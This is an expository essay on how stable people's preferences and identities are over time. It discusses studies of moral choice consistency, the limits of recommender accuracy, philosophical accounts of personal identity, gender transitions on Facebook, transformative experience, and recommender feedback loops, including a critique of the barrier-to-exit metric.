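Someone who finished all five sessions saw each repeated pair ten times. If they chose patient A eight times and patient B twice, their response stability was 8/10, or 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but a person who chose by coin toss would average about 0.62, so a score of 0.6 is no better than chance.

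On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on pairs with more trade-offs. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study by several of the same researchers, found similar results. It analysed 52 people who answered similar questions in up to ten sessions. Stability was above 98% on three easy pairs and between 85% and 88% on three disputed ones. Only five people were perfectly consistent.

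Few of these reversals were input errors. The software asked people to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer on answers that differed from their usual one, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

Like the Bradley–Terry model, response stability does not depend on the order of the answers. The table shows two invented participants who each saw one pair ten times.

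| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Response stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Late switch | A, A | A, A | A, A | A, A | B, B | 0.8 |
| Scattered | A, A | A, B | A, A | B, A | A, A | 0.8 |

The two participants have the same score, although the first may have changed her mind and the second twice gave different answers within a session of about 22 minutes.

#### Model stability

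The second measure comes closer to detecting a change of mind. For each participant, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to the 60 answers from each session, which estimated how much weight the person gave to each fact. They then had the models from two sessions judge the same 10,000 random pairs of patients. Leaving out a technical adjustment, the formula is

$$MS=\frac{p_{obs}-p_{exp}}{1-p_{exp}}$$

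Here $p_{obs}$ is the share of pairs on which the two models agreed, and $p_{exp}$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Two models that each choose patient A half the time would agree on half the pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, model stability is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.7, which means they reached 70% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Models from two sessions can also differ when the person hasn't changed, because 60 answers are not many for estimating eight weights. To account for this, Boerstler and colleagues created a baseline by fitting models to simulated answers from someone who always followed the same rules.

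#### What caused the changes

Participants were less consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients were nearly equal, and when they took more facts into account. Those who deliberated longer also had a modest tendency to be less consistent. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability isn't just random noise, but that doesn't quite follow, at least from the result about close calls. The Bradley–Terry model treats all inconsistency as random and still predicts the most reversals where two options have nearly equal scores.

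The researchers then divided participants at the median on each measure. The 147 people who were stable on both tended to simplify over time, relying more on the fact they considered most important. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many facts and changed the weights they gave them. This second pattern came with a strong correlation (0.74) between session number and cumulative change in weights, but part of that correlation arises because a cumulative total can't decrease.

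The researchers suggest two explanations for why people simplified. If people were getting tired and saving effort, an AI should probably learn from their earlier answers. If they were working out what they thought, it should learn from the later ones. The choices fit both explanations. Similarly, the people who kept reweighting the facts might have been answering at random, forming a view, or judging each case on its merits.

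More sessions might not show whether people were tired or had made up their minds, since either could lead them to keep giving simple answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to know people's reasons. They asked those who finished all five sessions how they had decided. But on one of three measures, the most consistent participants gave the least accurate reports, apparently because they said that more facts had mattered than their choices suggested.

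#### The effect on prediction

Unstable participants' answers were also harder to predict. The researchers trained a neural network on part of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was, on average, 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, but that model made more errors for every group.

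In three of four tests, predictions for the people who were unstable on both measures also got worse as they extended further ahead. Steady noise would make predictions poor from the start but wouldn't make them get worse. This is probably the study's best evidence that something about these people was changing, though it could have been their fatigue rather than their moral views.

The participants were also laypeople making hypothetical choices over a couple of weeks. Many had probably never thought about who should get a kidney, and may have constructed their preferences as they went along. A transplant surgeon might be much more consistent.

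### The ceiling on accuracy

If a participant gives their usual answer to a pair only 80% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 20% of the time. So at least part of the 16-point gap comes from participants' inconsistency rather than faults in the neural network.

People's inconsistent ratings limit how accurate a recommender can be, and researchers call this limit the "magic barrier". Suppose a woman rates the same film several times and gives it three stars as often as four. The best single prediction is 3.5, which is always wrong by half a star. Researchers usually report the root mean square error (RMSE), found by squaring the errors, averaging the squares and taking the square root. For this film, the RMSE can't fall below 0.5. *Less Can Be More* (2023) credits Said and colleagues with using inconsistent ratings to estimate the barrier, in order to judge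 how good recommenders really are.

Recommenders close to the barrier are hard to tell apart. If one has an error of 0.52 and another 0.53, their order might reverse if the same users rated the same films again. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) shows that this can happen, because the barrier itself varies from one round of ratings to the next. A company that picked the recommender with the lowest error might therefore be picking one that scored better by chance.

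The barrier also depends on what counts as noise. If the woman gave the film four stars at 20 and three at 30, her taste may have changed. A system that took the date into account could predict both ratings correctly, while one that ignored it would be off by at least half a star on average. So a designer who treats every change as noise will underestimate how accurate a system could be, and will stop looking for people who have changed.

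A study can also mistake changes in what people were shown for changes in their preferences. In *More of the Same?*, Kasangu, Starke and Trattner had 166 people use a news feed twice, 48 hours apart, and rate it each time. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between the two ratings was 0.54 for the quality of the recommendations and 0.43 for satisfaction with the articles people had chosen. This low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that people's preferences changed in two days, because the articles were different the second time and about half the participants got a feed made up mostly of unfamiliar topics.

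### Stability over years

The news study found no significant change in which topics people liked on average, but individuals' tastes may still have changed. If two people score 2 and 4 and have swapped scores ten years later, the average is the same although both have changed. If both scores instead rise by one point, the average changes but the order doesn't. Psychologists measure how well people keep their order with a test–retest correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position and about 0 if the old scores don't help predict the new ones.

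#### Risk

The largest body of evidence on a single preference concerns willingness to take risks. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 579,114 people and 358 measures of risk preference. They used a model that separates random error from lasting change. Its reliability figure is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error:

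| Type of measure | Example | Reliability |
|---|---|---:|
| Self-description | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 |
| Reported frequency | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 |
| Experimental task | Choosing between lotteries | 0.25 |

About three quarters of the differences between people in the experimental tasks were random error. What people said about themselves was much more stable than what they chose in the laboratory, which counts against the view that choices are better evidence than words. But this may be a problem with short, artificial tasks rather than with behaviour in general. Reports of how much people smoked had a reliability of 0.91, though that figure may partly reflect addiction.

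The measures also correlated only weakly with one another. The average correlation was 0.17, whereas *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites 0.5 as the minimum for two measures meant to capture the same thing. Random error could explain some of this gap, but Bagaïni and colleagues found that differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. "Risk preference" may therefore refer to several different things. If a bank found that a customer's answers about investing were stable, it would have learned little about how that customer drives.

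#### Values

Psychologists usually expect basic values, such as security or achievement, to last longer than everyday wants. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* says that researchers consider values "relatively stable" after childhood, but lists wars, economic crises, physical decline, marriage, parenthood and retirement as possible causes of change. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes a study of Australian adults who answered the same questions two years apart. The correlation between their answers was 0.58 for self-direction, the most stable value, and 0.26 for power, the least stable. Correlations this low allow for considerable change, but random error lowers them, so the values themselves were probably more stable than the figures suggest.

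There is little evidence on preference stability over longer periods. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* points out that most studies compare people of different ages at one time, so they can't separate the effects of ageing from those of growing up in a different era. Following the same people for years helps, but doesn't fully separate them. In German surveys from the 1990s, the importance people gave to family life peaked at around age 30 and was lower at around 60. In surveys from 2004 and 2008, it peaked at the same age but then stayed fairly level. A researcher with only the earlier data might have concluded that people naturally care less about family as they get older.

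#### Personality

Personality traits aren't preferences, but they affect what people want, and researchers have much better long-term data on them. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four Western countries. They estimated how the average level of each trait differs between the ages of 15 and 90, in standard deviations:

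| Trait | Change from 15 to 90 |
|---|---:|
| Extraversion | −0.78 |
| Openness | −0.54 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 |

By comparison, life satisfaction fell by 0.51 and self-esteem rose by 0.22, so personality changed about as much as things people usually regard as changeable. But these are changes in averages over 75 years, so they don't show how much any one person changed. They are also small enough per year that a system could safely ignore them for a long time.

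Wright and colleagues also asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. Their ratings correlated fairly well with the real overall changes (0.59), but they consistently underrated changes in personality. Because the rating scale ran from "not at all" to "a lot" and had no units, this result shows only that respondents underestimated personality change relative to changes in things like health and income.

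### How much people expect to change

People may also misjudge how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, or would change in the next ten. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. If people do underestimate how much they will change, a user who tells an assistant to remember a preference permanently may be sincere but wrong about what they will want later.

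The method has drawn several objections. The researchers compared, for example, how much change 30-year-olds predicted for the next decade with how much 40-year-olds remembered from the last one. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that this relies on people's memories rather than data about actual change. If the 40-year-olds exaggerated how much they had changed, the 30-year-olds' predictions might have been right.

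Berreby reports an objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that each of her five favourites, such as her favourite food and band, will be different in ten years. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same. But if the changes are independent, the chance that at least one will be different is $1-0.7^5$, or about 83%. She could therefore answer "no change" five times and still expect at least one to change. Berreby notes that this objection doesn't apply to the part of the study that compared past and predicted personality change.

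*Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* found that adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years, but didn't expect to become more so over the next ten. This gap may not be an illusion, because it roughly matches earlier research on how these traits develop. The adults may have been applying an accurate idea of how people age.

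The gap also varies between cultures. In four studies in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected to change less than they remembered changing, but Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered. The British participants also felt further from their past selves, and this difference accounted for the contrast. Some apparent overconfidence about the future may therefore come from how distant the past feels.

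## Identity change and the user profile

People who feel far from their past selves still expect to keep the money they saved back then. They are numerically the same person, even though their narrative identity may have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes biological and psychological accounts of numerical identity, and a user profile would have to record different information to respect each.

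### What makes someone the same person

On the biological account, a person continues to exist as long as the same living organism does. This fits the ordinary thought that an ultrasound picture shows a future adult, even though a twelve-week-old foetus has no beliefs or memories for the adult to inherit. It fits less well with how most people react to an imagined brain transplant. If surgeons moved Ann's brain into Beth's body, the person who woke up would remember Ann's life, and most people would say she was Ann, but on the biological account she would be Beth with a new brain.

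To respect this account, a system would need to record only which living human being each user is. A fingerprint is good evidence of that, but only evidence, because a person could lose her fingers and survive. The record would not need to include tastes or beliefs, so a religious conversion or a change of gender would not change it.

Most philosophers who have written about personal identity since the early 20th century prefer some version of the psychological account, on which people persist through their memories, beliefs, desires and other mental states. A version based on memory alone leads to a contradiction. Suppose a student pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and as an old woman she remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. If identity depended only on memory, the student and the lawyer would be the same person, and so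 would the lawyer and the old woman, but the student and the old woman would not.

The usual solution relies on a distinction that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Two stages of a life are *connected* if they have direct links, such as a memory of an experience, an intention later carried out, or a lasting desire. They are *continuous* if an overlapping chain of strong connections joins them. The old woman is continuous with the student, through the lawyer, even though few direct connections remain between them.

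Connectedness comes in degrees, unlike continuity, which either holds or doesn't. Suppose a woman keeps 80% of her beliefs, desires and intentions from each decade to the next and loses the rest at random. After 50 years she has $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of those she started with, even though continuity held throughout. If connectedness is what matters, at 20 she has less reason to care about herself at 70 than about herself at 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* gives the objection that people often weaken their connections with the past on purpose, by educating themselves or improving their characters, and it seems odd that this should give them less reason to care about who they become.

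A system that followed the psychological account would have to record a person's mental states, when they occurred, and which of them led to which. Most profiles record dated behaviour but not its causes. Some systems give old behaviour less weight, which looks like a rough allowance for fading connectedness, but a fixed rule tracks how much time has passed, not how much the person has changed. If the weight of a click halves every year, a click from a month ago keeps 94% of its weight even if the woman who made it has converted since, while one from three years ago has 12.5% even if she hasn't changed at all.

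Parfit also discussed an imaginary patient whose two brain hemispheres are transplanted into two different heads. Both recipients would be continuous with the patient, but one person can't be two people. User profiles divide like this easily. A user who copies her old assistant's memories into Gemini can keep using both assistants, and the two records will diverge while she remains one person.

The philosopher Marya Schechtman is best known for a third account, the narrative view, which concerns what makes someone the particular person they are. On this view, people make sense of their actions and experiences by fitting them into the story of a life. If a security camera shows Peter putting an apple in his pocket, he may have been stealing it, may have thought the apples were free, or may have been trying to keep his children from starving. The recording fits all three descriptions, and the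 rest of his life helps to show which is right.

A person's story about themselves has to be coherent and fit the world reasonably well, and other people have some influence over it. *Algorithmic identity and the narrative constitution of the self* (Cadelo, 2026) gives the example of people who think of themselves as writers but whose friends and families dismiss the idea because they have never published anything. The story also leaves most things out, and it can extend into the future, as when a 60-year-old plans his retirement around hiking and takes care of his knees.

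The narrative account of identity is the hardest for a system to respect. The system would have to record which episodes the user thinks mattered and what the user thinks they meant, and revise old entries in the light of new ones. *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interview in niin & näin, presents Schechtman's view of identity as an unfolding structure like a piece of music. A later passage of music can change how an earlier one sounds. Similarly, someone who leaves a church may come to see years of contented worship as years of fear. A program that only added "no longer attends church" to the end of a list would miss that change.

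### The statistical individual

*Artificial intelligence and identity* (Bjerring and Busch, 2024) describes how machine-learning systems represent a person as a vector, a list of numbers in which each number stands for a property, such as income or how often the person shops online. The systems then infer what else is probably true of the person from people with similar lists, known as the reference class. Bjerring and Busch call the result the "statistical individual" and argue that it gives no special place to a person's biological or psychological continuity, or to their life story.

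Suppose a bank records each applicant's income, years at their current address and number of late payments in the past three years. Two applicants are both recorded as (£30,000, 4, 6). One learned from a bad year and now keeps a careful budget, while the other has learned nothing. Because their vectors are identical, the software gives both the same risk of default. The late payments helped the first applicant become responsible, but the software treats them only as a reason to refuse him.

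The bank could add the date of each late payment to the applicant's vector. If borrowers who paid late and then paid on time for a year rarely defaulted, the software would learn to approve such people, though it would not represent any lesson they had learned. A reformed applicant would benefit only because enough earlier borrowers with similar records had also reformed. The bank also has a reason not to rely only on his own account of how he changed, since people who later default can give the same account.

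Bjerring and Busch's second claim is that the properties in these lists can be foreign to how people see themselves. Their main example is ASTA, a Danish system, no longer in use, that estimated how likely unemployed people were to stay out of work for a long time. Its 50 or so inputs included:

- whether the person allowed the job centre to send text messages;
- how many social workers had been involved in the case;
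- the average time of day of the person's meetings;
- the longitude of the person's home.

As a rough test, they suggest asking whether the person would mention the property in the relevant part of their autobiography. Few people would explain their career by their longitude, or their finances by how long they charge their phones. Yet researchers have linked charging habits to conscientiousness, which may help predict whether someone repays a loan.

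The test is easy to understand, but passing it doesn't make a profile fair. Cadelo retells the case of Rikke, a 54-year-old woman who was "very offended" by adverts about retirement savings. Her age would certainly appear in her autobiography, but she objected to the system's inference that she was old.

#### Assistants with written memories

Bjerring and Busch were writing about predictive models, which seem quite different from an assistant that keeps notes in ordinary English. A note might read "separated from her husband in March, moving to Leeds to be near her sister". All of that, including the date and the reason, could go into an autobiography. Bjerring and Busch's claim about foreign properties therefore seems wrong about the notes themselves.

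Their claim about continuity is stronger. English can express how one part of a life led to another, but an assistant's memory may list the separation beside a preference for oat milk, without showing that one matters more. Even a good summary may not be the user's own account. As Gaertner found with Gemini's memory log, much of it can be the software's interpretation of what the user meant.

An assistant that uses a note can also end up treating the user as a statistical individual. The language model that reads "separated in March" learned what usually goes with those words from a huge amount of text about other people. It might suggest a support group or a dating app because recently separated people often want one. That is still an inference from a reference class, even though the class no longer appears as a row of numbers. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues,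 2023), which appeared before personalised chatbots were widely available, lists "essentialism and profiling" among the risks of adapting language models to individual users.

The problem grows when the assistant acts for the user instead of only answering questions. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou discuss assistants that draw on a person's emails, calendar, location and messages. One definition they examine requires such an assistant to act as the user expects and avoid surprises. They add that users should be able to recognise its actions as something they would or could have done themselves. This is sensible for booking trains. But suppose a man who stopped drinking last week asks his assistant to arrange a meeting with a friend, and it books their usual pub, as he would have done before he stopped.

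### Identity as a process that remakes itself

A designer could change what the profile is supposed to represent instead of adding better facts to it. Lu, Kay and McKee (2022), in *Subverting machines, fluctuating identities*, argue that machine-learning systems usually treat identity as discrete, static and essential. Such systems assume that people fall into separate categories, stay in them everywhere, and belong there because of some inner fact. One of the paper's examples is Bob, who describes himself as heterosexual in a survey at work but looks only for men on a dating app. A system that combined the two records and tried to work out which was true would misunderstand him, because he was deciding what to tell his employer.

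Lu and colleagues propose treating identity as "autopoietic", a term two biologists introduced in 1972 for systems that keep producing their own parts, such as living cells. In their version, people construct identities and also use them, for example to find friends or exclude outsiders, and each process affects the other. When enough people use a category like "woman" or "Muslim" in a new way, the category changes, and so do the identities people can construct from it. In most software, however, the designer picks the categories that are useful to the model, and the people in them can't change what the categories mean.

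Lu and colleagues sketch several designs without building any. The most detailed uses actor-critic learning, a standard method in which one part of a program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how well they will turn out. Here, the state $s$ is what others can observe about a person and how they have reacted, and the action $a$ is the identity label that applies in that state. The critic estimates

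$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right]$$

where each $r$ is a reward, perhaps the person's satisfaction with the label at that moment, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For someone who has come out to her friends but not to her parents, the program could learn to use one name among friends and another at home. If she later told her parents, her satisfaction with the old name would fall and the program would gradually stop using it.

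The algorithm exists, but Lu and colleagues ask whether its reward would measure the user's satisfaction or only model it. If the system asked her, she would have to keep rating its descriptions of her. If it estimated her satisfaction from her behaviour, it would face all the difficulties of inferring preferences from choices. Lu and colleagues also admit that the program would need to learn in an environment that included her social network, which nobody knows how to specify, and that it might not cope with identities that were absent from its training.

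Another design asks the members of a community to describe themselves and then one another. A model trained on the answers would predict how one member sees another, without assuming that any one view is correct. Someone could build this for a small group of volunteers, though it would work only for people like them. The questions could also do harm, because asking people to describe a colleague's sexuality might expose something the colleague had chosen not to tell them.

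The easiest part to build is a text box that replaces the menu of categories and lets people describe themselves in their own words. Language models can now interpret such descriptions well. People would no longer have to divide their identity into separate categories, and their profiles would change with them if they kept their descriptions up to date. Users would still have little influence over how the model interprets a word like "woman", because that comes from its training.

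Lu and colleagues also doubt whether people would benefit from having their identities better understood, given that companies use these systems to hold attention and collect data. They hope that more fluid representations might instead make people "evasive, unprofitable subjects". The idea is appealing, but a company that depends on advertising seems to have little reason to pay for it.

### Changing gender on Facebook

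There is better evidence about what happens when a person changes and their records don't. In 2014, Haimson, Brubaker and colleagues surveyed transgender people who had transitioned while active on Facebook. Their paper, *Digital Footprints and Changing Networks During Online Identity Transitions*, analyses written answers from 283 respondents about what had been difficult and what they would change. Rakova and Chowdhury relied on this study when they argued that recommender systems should allow for identity transitions.

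| Subject of the answer | Share of participants |
|---|---:|
| Names | 19% |
| Photos | 19% |
| Gender markers | 19% |
| Showing different things to different people from one account | 20% |
| Moving to a new account | 8% |
| Adding or removing friends | 6% |
| Keeping more than one account | 5% |

The questions were mainly about difficulties, so these figures show what people chose to write about, not how often transitions on Facebook go badly. The participants were also mostly young, about nine in ten were white, and Facebook has changed since.

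Photos caused trouble partly because other people controlled them. Participants could untag themselves from a friend's photo but couldn't delete it, and they had to remove the tags one at a time. One man had six years of pictures to go through and expected them to bring back "some rough memories". One woman kept separate accounts for people who knew about her transition and people who didn't, and Facebook's face recognition suggested her former name for pictures of her. Another woman said people posted old photos of her as a male and tagged her to show what she "really" looked like.

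A name was easy to change in the settings, but everyone saw the same one, so changing it meant coming out to everyone at once. Some people wanted their families to see one name and their friends another. Facebook let users hide their gender from some people but not show different genders to different people. After one participant changed their gender to genderqueer, their mother's page still listed them as her son.

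Deleting everything had drawbacks too. One man moved to a new account so that new friends would see him as completely male, but he lost years of memories and some of his old friends. Another worried that people would find it odd if he had joined Facebook in 2006 but had no pictures or posts before 2011. Not everyone wanted to leave the past behind. About 44% of participants described wanting to forget it or actively managing what remained of it, 25% didn't, and the other participants' answers were unclear on this point.

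Haimson and colleagues remark, citing earlier work, that a transition is "rarely a linear path from one gender to another". It can include pauses, reversals and detours, and people's identities continue to adjust afterwards. The survey didn't measure this, but some answers fit it. One participant had tried using initials before choosing a name, and objected to Facebook's limit on name changes. Another wanted a way to remove old photos before being ready to come out. Haimson (2018) also treats transition as an in-between state in *Social Media as Social Transition Machinery*, based on 240 Tumblr blogs and 20 interviews. A field that switches once from "male" to "female" can't record this period, which may last for years.

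Most of these problems concern what other people could see, so the study supports Rakova and Chowdhury less directly than they suggest. It provides little evidence about whether Facebook's recommendations kept up with changes in its users' identities. A recommender that detected a transition immediately could even make matters worse. If it began suggesting transition support groups on a computer that a teenager shared with her parents, it might reveal to them that she is trans.

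### When present preferences can't decide

A person who transitions may have known for years what they want. With other changes, people can't know beforehand whether they will like the result, and the change itself will alter what they like.

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such changes in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted and say they love it, but that a human can't understand what it is like. Paul thinks having a first child is similar, because it teaches people something they could learn only by going through it and may change what they care about most. A childless woman therefore can't work out how much she would value being a parent by imagining it. If she uses her present preferences, she judges parenthood by standards she may soon give up, and if she uses her later ones, she relies on preferences she doesn't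 have and might never acquire.

A recommender could tell her, for instance, that 80% of people like her are glad they had children. But the parents in the survey judged by preferences that parenthood had given them, just as the vampires judged by preferences they gained from becoming vampires. Paul also thinks that a person who decided on such figures alone, ignoring her own view of the matter, would give up something important about making her own choices. Paul suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

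The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has replied that decision theory can handle uncertainty about one's own utilities. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 70% chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it would be worth −5. The expected utility of parenthood is then $0.7\times10+0.3\times(-5)=5.5$, which she can compare with the value of remaining childless. This handles her ignorance well, but it doesn't settle whether the utilities should reflect the preferences she has now or those she would have as a parent.

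Paul's examples make change look sudden, but in *Aspiration* (2018) the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who work towards a new value over months or years. A student takes a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music. She doesn't love it yet, so she can't fully say what is good about it, and she may have to bribe herself with chocolate to sit through a symphony. Callard calls her reason for listening "proleptic", meaning that it is based on a value she grasps only partly and expects to understand better.

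A music service would record that the student played 40 pop songs and abandoned one symphony. Cadelo argues more generally that people's present selves make their choices, so systems built on those choices are a poor guide to what their future selves aspire to. The student could tell the service about her second-order preference to love classical music, but that preference doesn't determine which pieces she should try or when she should give up. Her present tastes can't settle this either, because she is trying to change them. A good teacher could help, because a teacher already understands the value that the student is trying to learn.

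The service also could not easily tell the student apart from someone who only wants to seem cultured. Both might play the same symphonies and give the same explanation, and the student herself may not be sure which she is until much later.

### Promises, responsibility and trust

Systems have a reason not to let go of a user's past too readily, because other people rely on it. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will one day inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He expects to lose his socialist ideals as he ages, so he signs a document giving the land away that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. Years later he asks. If only psychological continuity matters, her promise still binds her, because an unbroken chain joins the young man to the older one. If only connectedness matters, it may not, since the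 young man she made the promise to has largely gone. If both matter, the promise may have lost some of its force. Deciding how an assistant should treat a user's own earlier instructions is a similar problem, but in Parfit's case the peasants also have a stake in the answer.

Responsibility raises the same difficulty. Parfit thought that people might deserve less blame for an old crime as their psychological connections to the earlier self who committed it weaken. This seems plausible for someone who has spent decades reforming. But memory alone can't be the test, because most people would still hold a man responsible for an assault he was too drunk to remember. People also shouldn't be able to escape their debts by changing their values.

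Trust depends on continuity in a more ordinary way. A marketplace seller with a hundred complaints against him could close his account and open another the next day. Even if he sincerely said he had changed, his next customer would want to know about the complaints. The borrower who learned to budget is in a similar position, but his year of punctual payments gives the bank some evidence that he has changed.

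These concerns don't require a profile to treat anyone's character as fixed. A debt stays with the numerically same person, so a lender needs to know that a woman who has changed her name and gender is the person who signed the loan. Her colleagues and the software that chooses her adverts don't need this information. The hard cases are those in which past conduct is evidence of present character, as when a man who once stole from an employer wants to become a charity's treasurer. He is the same man and may well have a different character now, but the charity can't tell that from his word alone.

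## Barrier-to-exit as a measure of how hard it is to change

Rakova and Chowdhury proposed barrier-to-exit to measure how much a user whose tastes have changed has to do before a recommender adjusts to the change. They built it on an earlier model of how users and recommenders change each other. A lender has good reason to wait for evidence that a borrower has changed, but a video service has less reason to keep showing horror films to someone who no longer likes them.

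### The feedback loop

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in an item $a$ at step $t$ by a number, $\mu_t(a)$, which is positive if the item appeals to the user and negative if it doesn't. The recommender learns from the user's clicks, and its recommendations can in turn shift the user's interests.

In the simulation, the user clicks on an item with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu_t(a)})$. Suppose a click raises interest in the item by 0.01 and passing over it lowers interest by 0.01. At an interest of 0 the user clicks half the time, so on average nothing changes. At an interest of 1 the user clicks 73% of the time, and the average change is

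$$0.73\times0.01-0.27\times0.01=0.0046$$

At −1, the average change is the same size but downward. Each showing therefore tends to push the user's interest further in the direction it already leans.

Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if their distance from their starting point, $\|\mu_t-\mu_0\|$, grows without bound. Degeneracy is weak if the distance can shrink between record highs, and strong if, for any given level, the distance eventually stays above it.

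The study compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time from a pool of 100. Choosing at random changed the user's interests most slowly. Two standard learning algorithms, which had to experiment to find out what the user liked, changed them faster. A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly and always showed the top five was faster still, and the fastest chose the items to which interest responded most strongly. So in this model, predicting people more accurately also changes them more. The best remedies were continual random exploration and a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time, though new items didn't stop the drift under the recommender that always showed the top five.

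The simulation assumes that exposure can strengthen an interest, so it can't show that this happens to real people, who also get bored. But the simulation does show which designs would make the problem worse if it does happen. Jiang and colleagues add that nobody observes a user's interests directly, so anyone studying the loop in a real service needs a proxy for those interests.

### Who supervises whom

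Rakova and Chowdhury drew this loop twice, once with the user as supervisor and once with the model. A person supervising a machine reads a display and acts through a controller. If the user supervises a recommender, the recommendations are the display and the user's clicks are the controller. If the model is the supervisor, it reads the clicks as its display and uses the recommendations as its controller to act on the user.

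Both drawings fit because each party responds to the other, but they don't show how well each can supervise. A pilot who switches off the autopilot can tell immediately that it is off, whereas someone who skips three horror films can't tell whether a fourth appeared because the software didn't treat the skips as a sign of dislike or because it needed more evidence. The software, meanwhile, records every response and adjusts towards a target its designers chose. If users are supervisors, they should be able to intervene without much difficulty, and barrier-to-exit is an attempt to measure that difficulty.

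### Calculating the barrier

The calculation starts from ratings. Each film has a relevance score for each category, such as how well the tag "horror" fits it. A user's score for category $i$ in period $t$ is the sum of their ratings, $r$, weighted by relevance, $m$:

$$c_t^i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}m_{tj}^i\,r_{tj}$$

Suppose someone gives 5 stars to a film with a horror relevance of 0.9, 4 stars to one with 0.5 and 2 stars to one with 0.1. Their horror score is 4.5 + 2 + 0.2 = 6.7.

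The next step sets an upper threshold, $X$, and a lower one, $Y$, from the user's scores over a moving window of recent periods:

$$X_t^i=\text{mean}+2\times\text{standard deviation},\qquad Y_t^i=\text{mean}-2\times\text{standard deviation}$$

A mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4 give thresholds of 20 and 4. The wide gap presumably keeps ordinary inconsistency in people's ratings from counting as a change. Rakova and Chowdhury then average the thresholds across all categories.

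A user leaves a category when their score goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one. The barrier is the sum of the scores along the way. Suppose the thresholds stay at 20 and 4 while a user's horror scores run 22, 15, 12, 9 and 3. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) adds only the scores between the thresholds, which gives 15 + 12 + 9 = 36. Rakova and Chowdhury's formula also includes the scores at either end, 22 and 3, which gives 61. The table applies both versions to other invented users.

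| User | Scores | Thresholds | Rystrøm | Rakova and Chowdhury |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Leaves gradually | 22, 15, 12, 9, 3 | 20 and 4 | 36 | 61 |
| Same, with twice the ratings | 44, 30, 24, 18, 6 | 40 and 8 | 72 | 122 |
| Leaves abruptly | 22, 3 | 20 and 4 | none | 25 |
| Never gets away | 22, 15, 12, 15, 12 | 20 and 4 | none | none |

If one user rates twice as many films of the same kinds as another, every score doubles, along with the mean, the standard deviation and the thresholds. The barrier-to-exit also doubles, even if the recommender treated both users the same way.

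For a user who abruptly stops watching horror, Rystrøm's version gives no barrier, because there is nothing between the crossings to add up, and Rakova and Chowdhury's version gives a low one. Neither would register whether the service kept recommending horror for months afterwards. This is a serious gap in a measure meant for identity transitions, since a bereavement or a conversion can change what someone wants within a day.

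A worse problem is that barrier-to-exit leaves out the people for whom leaving was hardest, those who never got away. A user might have wanted to give up horror all along and still found it in their feed every evening, but there is no barrier to report unless they cross the lower threshold.

The category score has faults. Every rating adds to it, including bad ones, so ten one-star ratings for pure horror films count as much as two five-star ratings. If a user's scores vary a lot, the lower threshold can fall below zero. With a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 7, it would be −2, and the user couldn't cross it even if they stopped rating films. Averaging the thresholds means that whether someone has left horror depends partly on how many comedies they rated. A designer could fix some of these faults fairly easily, for example by counting ratings below three stars as negative and dividing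 by the user's total activity.

### MovieLens and Amazon

Rakova and Chowdhury demonstrated the measure on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site whose ratings are often used in research. They calculated barriers for one user, number 3841, in 16 categories, including satire, dystopia, animation and horror. The demonstration shows that the barriers can be calculated, but one user's scores aren't enough to establish that the site made it hard for people to change. It also left out what MovieLens had recommended to this user, because the site's "Top Picks for You" lists weren't public.

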